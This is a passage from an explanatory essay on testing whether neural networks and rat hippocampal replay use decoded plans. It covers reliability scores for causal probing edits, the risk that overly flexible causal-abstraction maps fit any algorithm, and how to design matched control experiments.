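*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) turns this kind of check into a score. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the property it targets, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties. Both run from 0 to 1, and separate probes measure them. Reliability combines the two:

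reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability are both 0. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

Suppose an experimenter edits the planned direction of a box. A probe for the player's position assigns 80% to one square and 20% to another before the edit, and 60% and 40% after it. The probabilities shifted by 0.2, and the largest possible shift from that starting point is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

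*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses these scores to compare a new editing method with three older ones, on tests that include grammatical agreement. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a very small Pythia model, the new method scored perfectly on completeness, and it was more reliable than the others on all but one of the tests in the main comparison. The choice of editing method can therefore change the outcome of an experiment, and a failed edit may reflect a weakness in the method more than a property of the network.

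Even a high reliability score doesn't prove that a decoded plan is used, because the score comes from probes. It also covers only the properties that researchers thought to measure. An edit to a planned rhyme might leave grammar intact but change the topic, as may have happened when Maar and colleagues steered models between rhymes.

### Can any account be made to fit?

Insertion tests face a more general problem. To claim that a network follows an algorithm, such as "choose a rhyme, then write towards it", researchers need a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. They then change the activations for one step and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm. If it consistently does, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Most researchers use linear maps, which pick out directions in activation space, but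 the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under reasonable assumptions an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, so a successful test with such a map is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. For example, a Sokoban agent might have no plan at all. A sufficiently complicated map could solve the puzzle itself, work out which move the supposed plan calls for, and write in activations that produce that move. The agent would appear to follow every inserted plan, even though all the planning took place in the map.

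Requiring a linear map prevents this, but it can miss plans that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and conclude that causal abstraction needs additional assumptions about how networks encode information. Even a linear map can mislead, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a layer with random weights.

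Some results are harder to produce with an over-flexible map. Wu, Geiger and colleagues insist on testing a direction with examples that were not used to find it. Researchers can also repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, and distrust the method if it finds a plan there. In the Sokoban study, researchers edited the agent using probes they had fitted only to predict moves, so their success is better evidence than the success of a direction chosen for its effect.

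### What should a control match?

When an experiment disrupts a decoded plan, the control should disturb the animal or network by the same amount, at the same time and with the same force, and differ only in which plan it affects. Most existing controls differ in other ways too.

| Control | What it matches | What differs besides the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed pulses after ripples | Number and strength of pulses | Timing, and far fewer lost spikes |
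| Random vectors in the Sokoban agent | Layer, squares and rough size of the edit | The activations may be unlike any the network normally produces |
| State from an unrelated sentence | Layer and token | The replacement may be further from the original than another couplet's state |
| Interrupting replays of a different arm | Number and timing of interruptions | Little, if the replays have similar lengths and spike counts |
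| State from a run with another plan | Layer, token and a naturally occurring state | Little, if the two inputs differ only in what determines the plan |

Two pulses of the same voltage, or two vectors of the same length, can have very different effects. The force of disturbances is therefore better matched by measuring each one where it arrives, for instance by how much it changes prefrontal firing or the next layer's activations.

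The timing of the pulses has to match within the replay as well as within the trial. If the equipment recognises leftward paths after 40 milliseconds and rightward paths after 60, more of each rightward path will be replayed before the pulse interrupts it. The experimenter could delay the pulses for leftward paths by 20 milliseconds, or compare only replays that were equally far along when interrupted.

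Even then, one plan might matter more to the animal than the other for reasons unrelated to its direction. Experimenters can address this by using each plan as the control for the other. If interrupting leftward replays makes a rat miss rewards on the left, and interrupting rightward replays makes it miss those on the right, a difference in force or importance cannot explain both results.
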